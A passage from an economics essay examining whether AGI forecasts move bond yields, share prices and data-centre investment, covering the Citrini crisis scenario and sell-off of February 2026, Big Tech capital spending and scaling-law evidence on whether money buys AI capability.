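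That leaves growth and extreme outcomes. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the average release lowered the relevant interest rate by about 0.098 percentage points. With *γ* = 2, this means that either expected annual growth fell by 0.049 points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, expected annual growth would fall by about 1.5 points, which is most of the normal growth of an advanced economy, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome would fall by about 2.9 points.

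The second figure is especially hard to believe. The probability could fall by 2.9 points only if it was at least that high before ChatGPT. A risk of 2.9% a year comes to about 59% over 30 years and would have added roughly three points to long-term real yields, yet the 30-year real rate at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%. Changes in this probability also cannot fully explain the changes in bond prices. An extreme outcome would make ordinary Treasuries and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability would not affect their relative prices, but ordinary long-term Treasuries became more expensive relative to TIPS.

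Andrews and Farboodi call these magnitudes surprisingly large and the assumptions behind them implausible. The formula treats the whole economy as one person who owns everything, so it doesn't account for who gains from AI.

Maresca addresses that question in a 2026 paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In his model, AI automates most work and the gains go to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who depend on wages expect to become poorer, so they want to save in something safe. The safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, which would add 18 points to the rate under the simple formula. Maresca had reached the opposite result a year earlier, in his model of households competing for a share of the machines. Blockworks, a financial news site, quotes him as saying that the two papers "bracket the range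 of theoretical possibilities".

Rates also fall in Caballero's model of the AI boom, because owners save more as they grow richer. When good AI news raises their wealth, they could put some of the extra saving into bonds. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one does not require anyone to expect to become poorer.

Good AI news might also make the American government a safer borrower. Kung and Paron, writing with Hanno Lustig in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue, while its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the reverse effect. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower Treasury yields by about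 70 basis points. At that rate, yields would fall by 10 basis points if investors expected only about 0.014 points of extra growth a year, so this explanation requires a much smaller change in their expectations than the others do. It assumes, however, that Congress would not use most of the windfall for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

Each explanation has trouble with some of the evidence.

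| Explanation of falling yields | Expected growth after good AI news | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect less growth | Falls | The implied fall over 30 releases is about 1.5 points |
| Investors see less chance of extinction or abundance | Unchanged | They must have started with a very high estimate |
| Gains go to owners of risky assets | Rises | Share prices did not rise unusually around releases |
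| Richer owners save more | Rises | Share prices did not rise unusually around releases |
| The government becomes a safer borrower | Rises | Insurance against an American default did not get cheaper |

None of these difficulties is decisive. Andrews and Farboodi looked at the S&P 500 and the chip designer Nvidia, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both private throughout the period, so owners could have made much of their gains outside the stock market. The default insurance they examined covers only five years, while the worry about American debt is about later decades.

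Other evidence is also inconclusive. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, an analysis by the investment firm PIMCO, attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return that investors demand for tying up their money for years. That suggests stronger demand for safe assets, but workers who fear for their wages, newly rich shareholders and lenders reassured about the national debt would all increase that demand.

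None of the explanations clearly accounts for why yields fell after good news but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was not really bad. Metaculus forecasters also estimate the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040. That probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around releases that moved the other forecast earlier, and by 0.5 points even around those that moved it later. However, most of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, after which forecasters were already more than 95% sure.

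Data from more releases will make the size of the effect clearer but not its cause, because most of the explanations predict the same fall in yields. Knowing who buys the bonds would help more. Maresca's account would be more plausible if pension funds and ordinary savers were buying around releases, and Caballero's would be if the buyers were mainly wealthy technology investors. Asking bond-fund managers for their growth forecasts before and after a major release would distinguish the explanation in the first row of the table from those in the last three.

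### Whether falling yields make AI cheaper to build

The bond market provides evidence of investors' beliefs, but not of money reaching AI developers, which is what the funding step requires. Money spent on new Treasuries goes to the government, and Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual trading in Treasuries around releases. Technology companies' capital spending is much more direct evidence on the funding step, and economists have also inferred high growth expectations from it.

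Lower yields could still help AI developers indirectly by making borrowing cheaper. Yields on the bonds of financially sound companies also fell around the releases that brought AI closer. But the saving is small. Halperin mentioned a bond of about $27 billion that Meta had issued to build data centres. A yield ten basis points lower would save Meta $27 million a year. If Meta spent the whole sum on chips that last five years, the chips would lose $5.4 billion in value each year, 200 times the saving.

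Repeated declines could add up to a larger one, but there is little sign that they have. Björkegren's pooled result is close to zero, and the 30-year real rate was more than a percentage point higher in March 2026 than at the end of 2022. Halperin thinks AI companies' borrowing is probably already pushing rates up.

The effect on AI developers also depends on why yields are falling. In Caballero's model, lower rates sustain investment in AI, so the forecast helps to finance the development it predicts. In Maresca's 2026 model, the safe rate falls to nearly zero, but the extra return that shareholders demand for taking risk rises from 6% to more than 20%. An AI company could then find it harder to raise money by selling shares, even though the government could borrow at almost no interest.

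If the simple formula is right, belief in AGI could become partly self-defeating once most lenders shared it. If bond investors came to expect 11% growth and the real interest rate rose by 18 points, Meta would pay nearly $5 billion more in interest every year to borrow its $27 billion. Meta might still go ahead if it expected its profits to grow even faster, but companies that expected less growth would have to cancel their data centres. So far, AI developers have borrowed from people who do not expect explosive growth and who therefore charge lower interest rates.

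## The February 2026 share sell-off after a published AI crisis scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment-research firm, published a fictional account of an economic crisis caused by AI that works extremely well. American shares fell the next day, and newspapers gave the story as one of the reasons. Unlike a new AI model, which bond investors can evaluate, the story contained no new facts, so any effect it had on share prices came from the forecast alone.

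Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Alap Shah, a hedge-fund investor, suggested the idea and is credited as co-author. The preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". At the end, the writers say they are certain that some of the scenario will not happen, but equally certain that machine intelligence will keep improving.

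### From cheap agents to unpaid mortgages

The scenario begins with AI agents that write software. By 2026 a company can threaten to build its own version of a program it rents, and one buyer gets a 30% discount by doing so. Software firms charge by the user, so a customer that lays off 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its licences. The software firms then lay off their own staff and spend the savings on AI.

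By early 2027 consumers have agents that shop for them. The agents check every delivery app for the lowest fee, so DoorDash no longer benefits from being the app people open out of habit. They also pay in digital currencies to avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments, which hurts Mastercard and American Express.

Citrini estimates that white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending. In its scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar jobs therefore cuts that spending by 3% to 4%. Consumer companies then earn less, so they replace more staff with AI.

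The trouble then spreads to lenders. Private-credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, have financed software firms assuming that customers will keep renewing. When those firms default, the losses reach life insurers that put savers' money into the loans. Finally, people with excellent credit records struggle to repay their mortgages because they earn less than when they borrowed.

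| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | First layoffs, with rising profits and share prices |
| October 2026 | S&P 500 share index near 8,000; job openings below 5.5 million |
| April–June 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| July–September 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000; software loans default |
| November 2027 | Financial markets crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment at 10.2%; S&P 500 down 38% from its peak |

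Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". Whether the loop slows down depends on how many further layoffs each layoff causes, which Citrini does not estimate. If every 100 layoffs lead to another 50, those 50 lead to 25, and the total approaches 200. If every 100 lead to another 90, the total approaches 1,000. The total grows without limit only if every 100 lead to at least 100 more.

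### Monday's losers

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7% on Monday 23 February, the Associated Press reported (Choe 2026, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*). The S&P 500 rose 0.8% on Tuesday (Rennison 2026, *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street*), leaving it about a quarter of a per cent below Friday's close.

Individual companies' shares moved much more. The table combines figures from Choe and Rennison, IBM's fall as reported by Digit, and three CNN figures quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *More takes on Citrini* (2026).

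| Company | Did Citrini name it? | Change on Monday | Other news about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKR | Yes | −8.9% | |
| American Express | Yes | −7.2% | |
| DoorDash | Yes | −6.6% | |
| Blue Owl | Yes | −3.4% | Continuing worry about its loans to software firms |
| IBM | No | −13% | Anthropic said Claude could rework COBOL, a language IBM's mainframes rely on |
| Datadog | No | More than −10% | |
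| CrowdStrike | No | −9.8% | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws |
| AppLovin | No | −9.1% | Continuing worry about AI competition |
| Expedia | No | −7% | |
| United Airlines | No | −5.2% | A snowstorm cancelled thousands of flights |

A former Morgan Stanley analyst told Quartz, in *Doomsday Substack post rattles markets*, that "every stock that got mentioned got mauled", but many stocks that Citrini never mentioned also fell sharply. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) refers to stocks named in the report and then lists the falls of Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, none of which Citrini had named. The table can't show whether being named mattered, because reporters mention companies Citrini didn't name mainly when their shares have fallen a long way.

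Investors also had broader economic news to consider. On Friday the Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's main tariffs, and on Saturday he raised their temporary replacement from 10% to 15%. Investors were worried about a possible attack on Iran, and Nvidia was about to report its profits.

Investors feared the effects of AI before Citrini published its scenario. On 12 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. AppLovin had lost about 38% of its value in 2026 before the scenario was published.

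Software shares were still depressed three weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported on 17 March that 97% of the software and services companies in the S&P 500 were at least 10% below their highs of the past year. By then a war with Iran was under way, and many of those companies had been falling since the autumn, so the figure is weak evidence of how long Citrini's influence lasted.

### How to test whether the story did it

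Economists usually approach such questions with an event study. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract the expected change from the actual one:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*ₘ),

where *R* is the share's return, *R*ₘ is the market's, and *α* and *β* come from the months before the event. If American Express had an *α* of zero and a *β* of 1.2, a 1% fall in the market would predict a 1.2% fall in its shares. The actual fall of 7.2% would leave an abnormal return of −6.0%. *Event Studies*, a chapter in an online textbook, stresses that such a number is only descriptive. It would include the effect of anything else that hit American Express that day.

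A better test would match each named company with a similar unnamed one, such as Uber with Lyft or KKR with Carlyle. If the named companies fell 6% on average and their matches 4%, being named would seem to account for two percentage points of their fall. That figure would understate the story's full effect if Citrini's readers sold Lyft as well as Uber, and overstate it if they sold Uber to buy Lyft. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes the second problem, using the example of bad news about Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD.

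The timing was also bad for an event study. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that the standard method is especially unreliable in volatile periods and when an event's timing is related to market conditions. In the weeks before the story, individual shares had moved nearly seven times as much as the stock index, according to Barclays analysts quoted by Rennison. The paper recommends comparing each company with a weighted mix of other shares that had tracked it closely. A researcher could also allow for each company's general exposure to AI, using the index from *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), which is built from records of how much people use AI models.

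Nobody seems to have published an event study of the Citrini episode. The nearest evidence concerns the campaign to "defund the police". *Mispricing Narratives after Social Unrest* (Ba) reports a survey experiment in which reading about the protests made people, including finance professionals, worse at predicting the share prices of companies that supply the police. Information about what the companies sold improved the predictions. Researchers could run a similar experiment by giving Citrini's story to randomly chosen investors and asking them to value American Express.

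The timing of Monday's fall is weak evidence about its cause. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before fear of AI took hold. Investors had known about the tariffs since Saturday, so a fall caused by tariffs should have begun at the opening. Citrini's story had been public since Sunday but was still spreading. The story probably contributed to the losses of payment and delivery companies, since neither Anthropic's products nor the snow explains why American Express fell seven times as far as the index. It explains much less of the losses at IBM and CrowdStrike.

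### Would spending collapse?

Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called the story "science fiction", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published the most detailed reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It pointed out that unemployment was 4.28%, job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and daily use of AI at work was stable.

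Its central objection is that one person's lost wages become someone else's income. In Citrini's own example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million and the company keeps the other $15 million. If the workers would have spent 90% of their lost wages, their spending falls by $27 million. Total demand then falls by $12 million if the suppliers and shareholders spend or invest only half of their gain, but does not fall if they spend or invest 90% of it.

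Citadel Securities adds that output cannot boom while demand collapses, because everything produced is counted in the national accounts as consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. This is a fair criticism of the early part of Citrini's scenario, but by 2027 the scenario has output shrinking too, which is consistent with national accounting. The more important question is how much investment would grow. Citrini imagines the largest technology companies spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres during the slump. That is close to the $650 billion a year that Citadel Securities reports for early 2026, so investment in the scenario holds up but does not grow enough to replace the lost wages.

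Rising computing costs could also slow the loop. If companies automate quickly, their demand for computing power raises its price, making people cheaper for some tasks. Anthropic's third-quarter loss, partly due to compute rented at short notice, shows that shortages can be expensive. But in Citrini's story an AI agent does the work of a $180,000-a-year manager for $200 a month, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper.

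In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman accepts that AI might ruin many businesses but rejects the wider crisis. Cheaper services leave other people with more to spend, so he thinks a recession would follow only if the losers were deep in debt and had to cut back sharply. He sees no evidence that they are. Citrini gives debt a large role, but the size of the mortgage market doesn't show how many borrowers are both close to their limit and likely to lose their jobs.

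Speed matters to all these arguments, since a slow change gives workers time to find other jobs. The economist Anil Kashyap thought Citrini's scenario had large organisations reacting far faster than is plausible. He was answering a poll of finance experts, reported in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, on whether an AI productivity boom would substantially lower the share prices of firms with many white-collar staff. Weighted by confidence, 10% agreed, 29% disagreed and 61% were uncertain. James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, has replied that agents can spread unusually fast because they arrive as features of products people already use, according to StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*. This is plausible for shopping, but less so for a company that has to reorganise whole departments.

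It is easy to write a coherent story about either a boom or a crisis. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, by the investor Bloch (2026), copied Citrini's format to describe a June 2028 with unemployment at 3.1%.

### How the fear could come true

A low share price can change what a company's managers do. In Citrini's scenario, boards put pressure on software firms whose shares have fallen 40% to 60%, and the firms respond by cutting staff and buying AI. By selling the shares, investors who expected AI to replace office workers would have hastened that replacement.

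A forecast can fulfil itself more directly through credit. Suppose a software company earns $60 million a year before interest and has a $500 million loan at 9%, which costs it $45 million a year. If lenders start to think AI will take its customers, they may demand 13% when the loan comes due. The interest would then be $65 million, which the company could not pay even if it had lost no customers. This is the closest parallel to Merton's bank. An ordinary run on the lenders is less likely. As Citrini points out, many private-credit funds lock up their investors' money for seven to ten years.

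The forecast could also affect hiring. Later that week the payments company Block announced layoffs, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey gave "intelligence tools" as the reason. Block's shares rose nearly 14% the next day, according to Disruption Banking. Block had presumably planned the cuts before Citrini published, but a rise like that encourages managers elsewhere to cut jobs too, whether or not AI can do the work.

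Shah confirmed to the press that his hedge fund had bet against businesses it expected AI to disrupt, according to Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini's AI Scenario?* Like Aschenbrenner, he stood to profit if other investors believed his forecast.

The same fear could also prevent the crisis. When frightened investors sell too cheaply, others buy, as some did on Tuesday. If spending weakened, the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates, though Citrini argues that this would not restore jobs lost to AI. Payments to displaced workers would help more. Shah has called for a tax on windfall gains from AI. If Congress passed one because it feared his scenario, the scenario could prove self-defeating, as Merton thought Marx's prediction had.

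### The scenario at the end of 2026

So far the American economy looks healthier than in the scenario. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than in February, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. To reach 10.2% by June 2028, unemployment would have to rise by about a third of a percentage point every month. In the recession that began at the end of 2007, unemployment took 22 months to rise from 5% to 10%.

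Pay did not match Citrini's scenario either, at least at the start of 2026. The scenario has real wages falling for most of the year. *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring living standards, cites research that weekly pay in the industries most exposed to AI had risen 16.7% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% in the whole economy. The paper also counts 27,645 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first quarter of 2026, fewer than two for every 10,000 American workers, though such counts leave out people whom companies never hired.

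American shares have risen less than Citrini imagined. Its scenario put the S&P 500 at 8,000 in October, 17% above its close on the Monday of the sell-off, but by December American shares had risen less than 10% for the year.

None of this refutes the scenario, because Citrini expected unemployment to look normal through 2026. In it, professionals who still have jobs are cutting back on spending by February 2027, and the economy is in recession by that spring.

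## The data-centre boom: whether money raised on forecasts buys the predicted capability

The data-centre boom is larger than the optical-fibre boom was, even relative to the size of the economy. It is the best evidence so far on whether more money produces the predicted technology.

### What the totals include

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Their total for 2025 was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Wachter and Wachter give a longer record that also includes Oracle, drawn mostly from company filings.

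| Year | Five companies' capital spending | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155bn | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226bn | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381bn | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755bn | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090bn | 3.4% |

Their total for 2025 is lower than the four-company figure partly because Microsoft's financial year ended that June. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The percentages are approximate because the companies also build abroad.

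All these totals include things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. They leave out Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist data-centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate, since no company had issued official guidance for that year.

By late October 2026, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by the same five companies, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Part of it will become capital spending in 2027 and later, so adding it to the annual totals would count some money twice.

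### Reading beliefs from the spending

A company that buys $100 billion of chips presumably expects to earn the money back. Wachter and Wachter use this idea to estimate how much more productive managers think AI has become. Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each is

*Y* = *z*^(1−*α*) *K*^*α*,

where *K* is capital, *z* is productivity and *α* is one third. Companies add capital until the last dollar only just covers the equipment's loss of value and the return that investors require. In this model the best amount of capital rises in proportion to *z*, so if AI becomes *m* times as productive, companies want *m* times as much AI capital.

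Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and that the $155 billion of 2022 was just enough to make up for this. The five companies therefore started with 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. They were on course to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. In the model, this money replaces a year's losses on the old stock, enlarges the stock *m*-fold, and then replaces three years' losses on the larger stock:

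620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*] = 2,452.

The solution is *m* ≈ 2.7. About half of the money, $1,250 billion, goes on the last item, replacing equipment in the enlarged stock. The figure for 2027 is uncertain, but *m* would still be about 2.4 if spending that year only matched 2026.

A single jump of this size would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, far more than Acemoglu's forecast implies. Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another equal jump in 2029 and the same chance of one in 2030. If both arrived, the extra growth by 2030 would be 58 points and AI would make up 39% of the economy. The investment data support only the first jump. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% for the other two to represent the greatest uncertainty.

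They also model Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million additional workers producing $52 trillion a year. That would take about three further jumps, one more than in their most extreme scenario. The companies are therefore spending far less than they would if they were sure Amodei was right and were able to build quickly enough.

As Wachter and Wachter point out, all this measures what managers believe, and managers can be wrong together, as they were about fibre. Rivalry can also inflate the total. If five companies each build enough to serve 40% of the market, they have built twice what the market needs. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company and found that the expected jump implied by its spending ranged from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle.

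### A loop in which AI pays for more AI

In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI's productivity jumps for reasons outside the model. In *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research organisation Epoch AI, investment makes AI more capable. It buys chips and research, which together determine effective compute, the combination of chips and better methods that Aschenbrenner extrapolated. More effective compute lets AI take over more kinds of task and do more of each. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more chips and research. The expectation of automation therefore justifies investment that brings it closer.

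A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions in GATE, and in the basic version this planner knows exactly how much compute automation requires. The forecast behind the investment is therefore always correct. GATE shows how a true forecast could make the predicted automation arrive sooner, but not whether a false forecast could come true. The coordination problem of the ten investors also cannot arise in GATE, because it has only one investor.

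In an optional extension, the planner is uncertain how much compute is needed for automation and learns from results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation. By the same logic, overly pessimistic investors would spend less and take longer to discover their mistake.

GATE leaves out the quality and availability of training data, the invention of new tasks for people, and competition between developers. Its loop depends on the assumption that more effective compute reliably produces more capable AI.

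### What a scaling law promises

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems and receives a reward when it succeeds.

A simple way to measure progress in pretraining is loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and averages the results over many words. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A more recent model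 scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next piece of text.

A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers use more compute and data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the best-known study, in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the relationship followed a smooth curve across six orders of magnitude. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the avoidable loss. Raising a training budget from $10 million to $100 million then removes a fifth, and removing a fifth of the remainder requires a budget of $1 billion. More spending keeps reducing the loss, but each further reduction of a fifth costs ten times as much, which is why forecasts such as Aschenbrenner's assume enormous investment.

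The law predicts a model's loss, not what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that after OpenAI published its loss record, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. An investor can therefore be fairly confident of buying a better predictor without knowing whether it will be AGI.

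### Compute and methods

Growth in compute appears to have contributed more to progress in AI training than better methods, which also reduce loss and might seem much cheaper than data centres. According to a 2024 estimate, better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute used grew about ten-million-fold. Together, these gains amount to about eleven factors of ten, of which compute contributed roughly seven.

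Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much extra compute the models then needed to make up for the loss. Most of the improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain, and together they gave less than tenfold. The exception was the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which needed about an eighth of the compute of an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold advantage. They could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold, and attributed 88% of it, measured in factors of ten, to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

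Both improvements help more at larger scale, so some of the progress credited to methods happened only because companies also bought more chips. However, this conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), thousands of times fewer than leading models.

Data matters too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with public methods and datasets from different years. They found that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But they argue that the new designs were valuable mainly because they prevented the failures that occur as models grow, which made very large training runs possible.

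Some evidence suggests that a small company can make progress cheaply. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the pretraining quality of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $0.5 million. A $4 million run beat every publicly available base model on tests of loss. These figures exclude the cost of the research that found the training recipe. But if others can repeat the result, reaching a given loss may soon cost far less than the data-centre plans imply.

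### Seven times faster

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use this measure to agree on shared safety standards, though publishing it revealed OpenAI's progress to competitors.

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to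 the middle of that range would take about three years at the old rate and five months at the new one.

It is unclear how much of the acceleration came from spending. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not training compute, which Raschka would like to see. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, plausibly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model code-named Spud, using computing power it already had. If so, the fast rate since February partly reflects catching up. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the 0.76 model in 2026, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, about twice METR's earlier rate rather than seven times.

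The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be a result of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small, and the way its models divide text into pieces had also changed. Mowshowitz thinks such an error is possible but unlikely. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and it also shows loss falling over time.

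Loss also does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. The rate for models without such reasoning was 6 points a year. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equals about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

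The years before 2026 therefore give mixed evidence on whether more money buys more capability. The five companies' capital spending rose from about $150 billion in 2023 to $381 billion in 2025, while OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved. Its models became much more capable anyway, because researchers found a better way to use compute after pretraining. The larger budget gave them more compute, but it did not guarantee that they would find this method.

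### What less money would have bought

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a way to estimate how fast AI would improve if companies stopped adding compute. He compares this year's methods with last year's, using last year's compute for both. In his invented example, a company triples its compute between 2025 and 2026 and also improves its methods. The new model is as good as one trained by the 2025 methods with ten times the 2025 compute. Had compute stayed the same, the new methods would have matched only a 2.5-fold increase in compute. Gains of 2.5-fold a year take about two and a half years to compound to tenfold, so without more compute the company would need that long to make the progress it made in one year.

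The true delay could be longer, because companies with less money would also employ fewer researchers and run fewer experiments, so methods would improve more slowly. It could also be shorter, because even a constant budget buys more compute each year as chips improve, and researchers short of compute might turn to methods like Magic's.

Leading developers have not published the comparison that Davidson asks for. But the scaling experiments and the value of methods that work best at large scale make it hard to believe that AI would have advanced as fast on 2022 budgets. For measurable capabilities, AI resembles the project in the ten-investor example whose chance of success rises with the number of investors. It is less certain how far this is true of AGI, because nobody knows what loss or what kind of training AGI requires.

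### Power, chips and memory

Power stations cannot be built quickly, even if everyone believes the forecast that calls for them. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite an International Energy Agency projection of 950 terawatt-hours by 2030. In November 2026 the agency projected 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The later projection is equivalent to an average of 114 gigawatts, up from about 55 in 2025.

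Wachter and Wachter's scenarios may require much more than this. The paper assumes that a data centre costs $12.5 billion per gigawatt, but cites another estimate as high as $40 billion.

| Further jumps in AI productivity by 2030 | AI capital companies would want | Power at $12.5bn per gigawatt | Power at $40bn per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.8tn | 141 GW | 44 GW |
| One | $4.7tn | 380 GW | 119 GW |
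| Two | $12.8tn | 1,020 GW | 319 GW |

With two more jumps, the five companies would want about three to nine times as much power as the agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Even if the technology were ready, much of the growth in that scenario would probably have to come later.

The agency also reports long waits for grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the manufacturing stage that joins processors to memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and the agency does not expect companies to build them all. AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

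When supply is short, extra money first raises prices. If memory makers can produce only 10% more next year and AI companies raise their memory budgets by 50%, most of the extra money will go to higher prices. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd saw signs that the price of compute might already be rising. High prices encourage manufacturers to build new plants, but this takes years. Rising prices also weaken the link between spending and belief in Wachter and Wachter's model, which does not adjust for inflation and so counts more expensive equipment as more equipment.

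### What the spending has to earn

Suppose that the four companies spend the full $740 billion in 2026, that the assets last five years, and that investors require a 10% annual return. To recover the money with equal annual payments, the companies need

740 × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) ≈ $195 billion

a year for five years, after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. The answer depends heavily on how long the assets last. Buildings last for decades, but Wachter and Wachter assume about four years for chips and servers, and a required return of 15%.

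| Required return | Life of the assets | Needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | $120bn |
| 10% | 5 years | $195bn |
| 10% | 4 years | $233bn |
| 15% | 4 years | $259bn |

Each amount pays for only one year's purchases. If the companies spent $740 billion every year on assets that lasted five years, they would eventually need about $975 billion a year.

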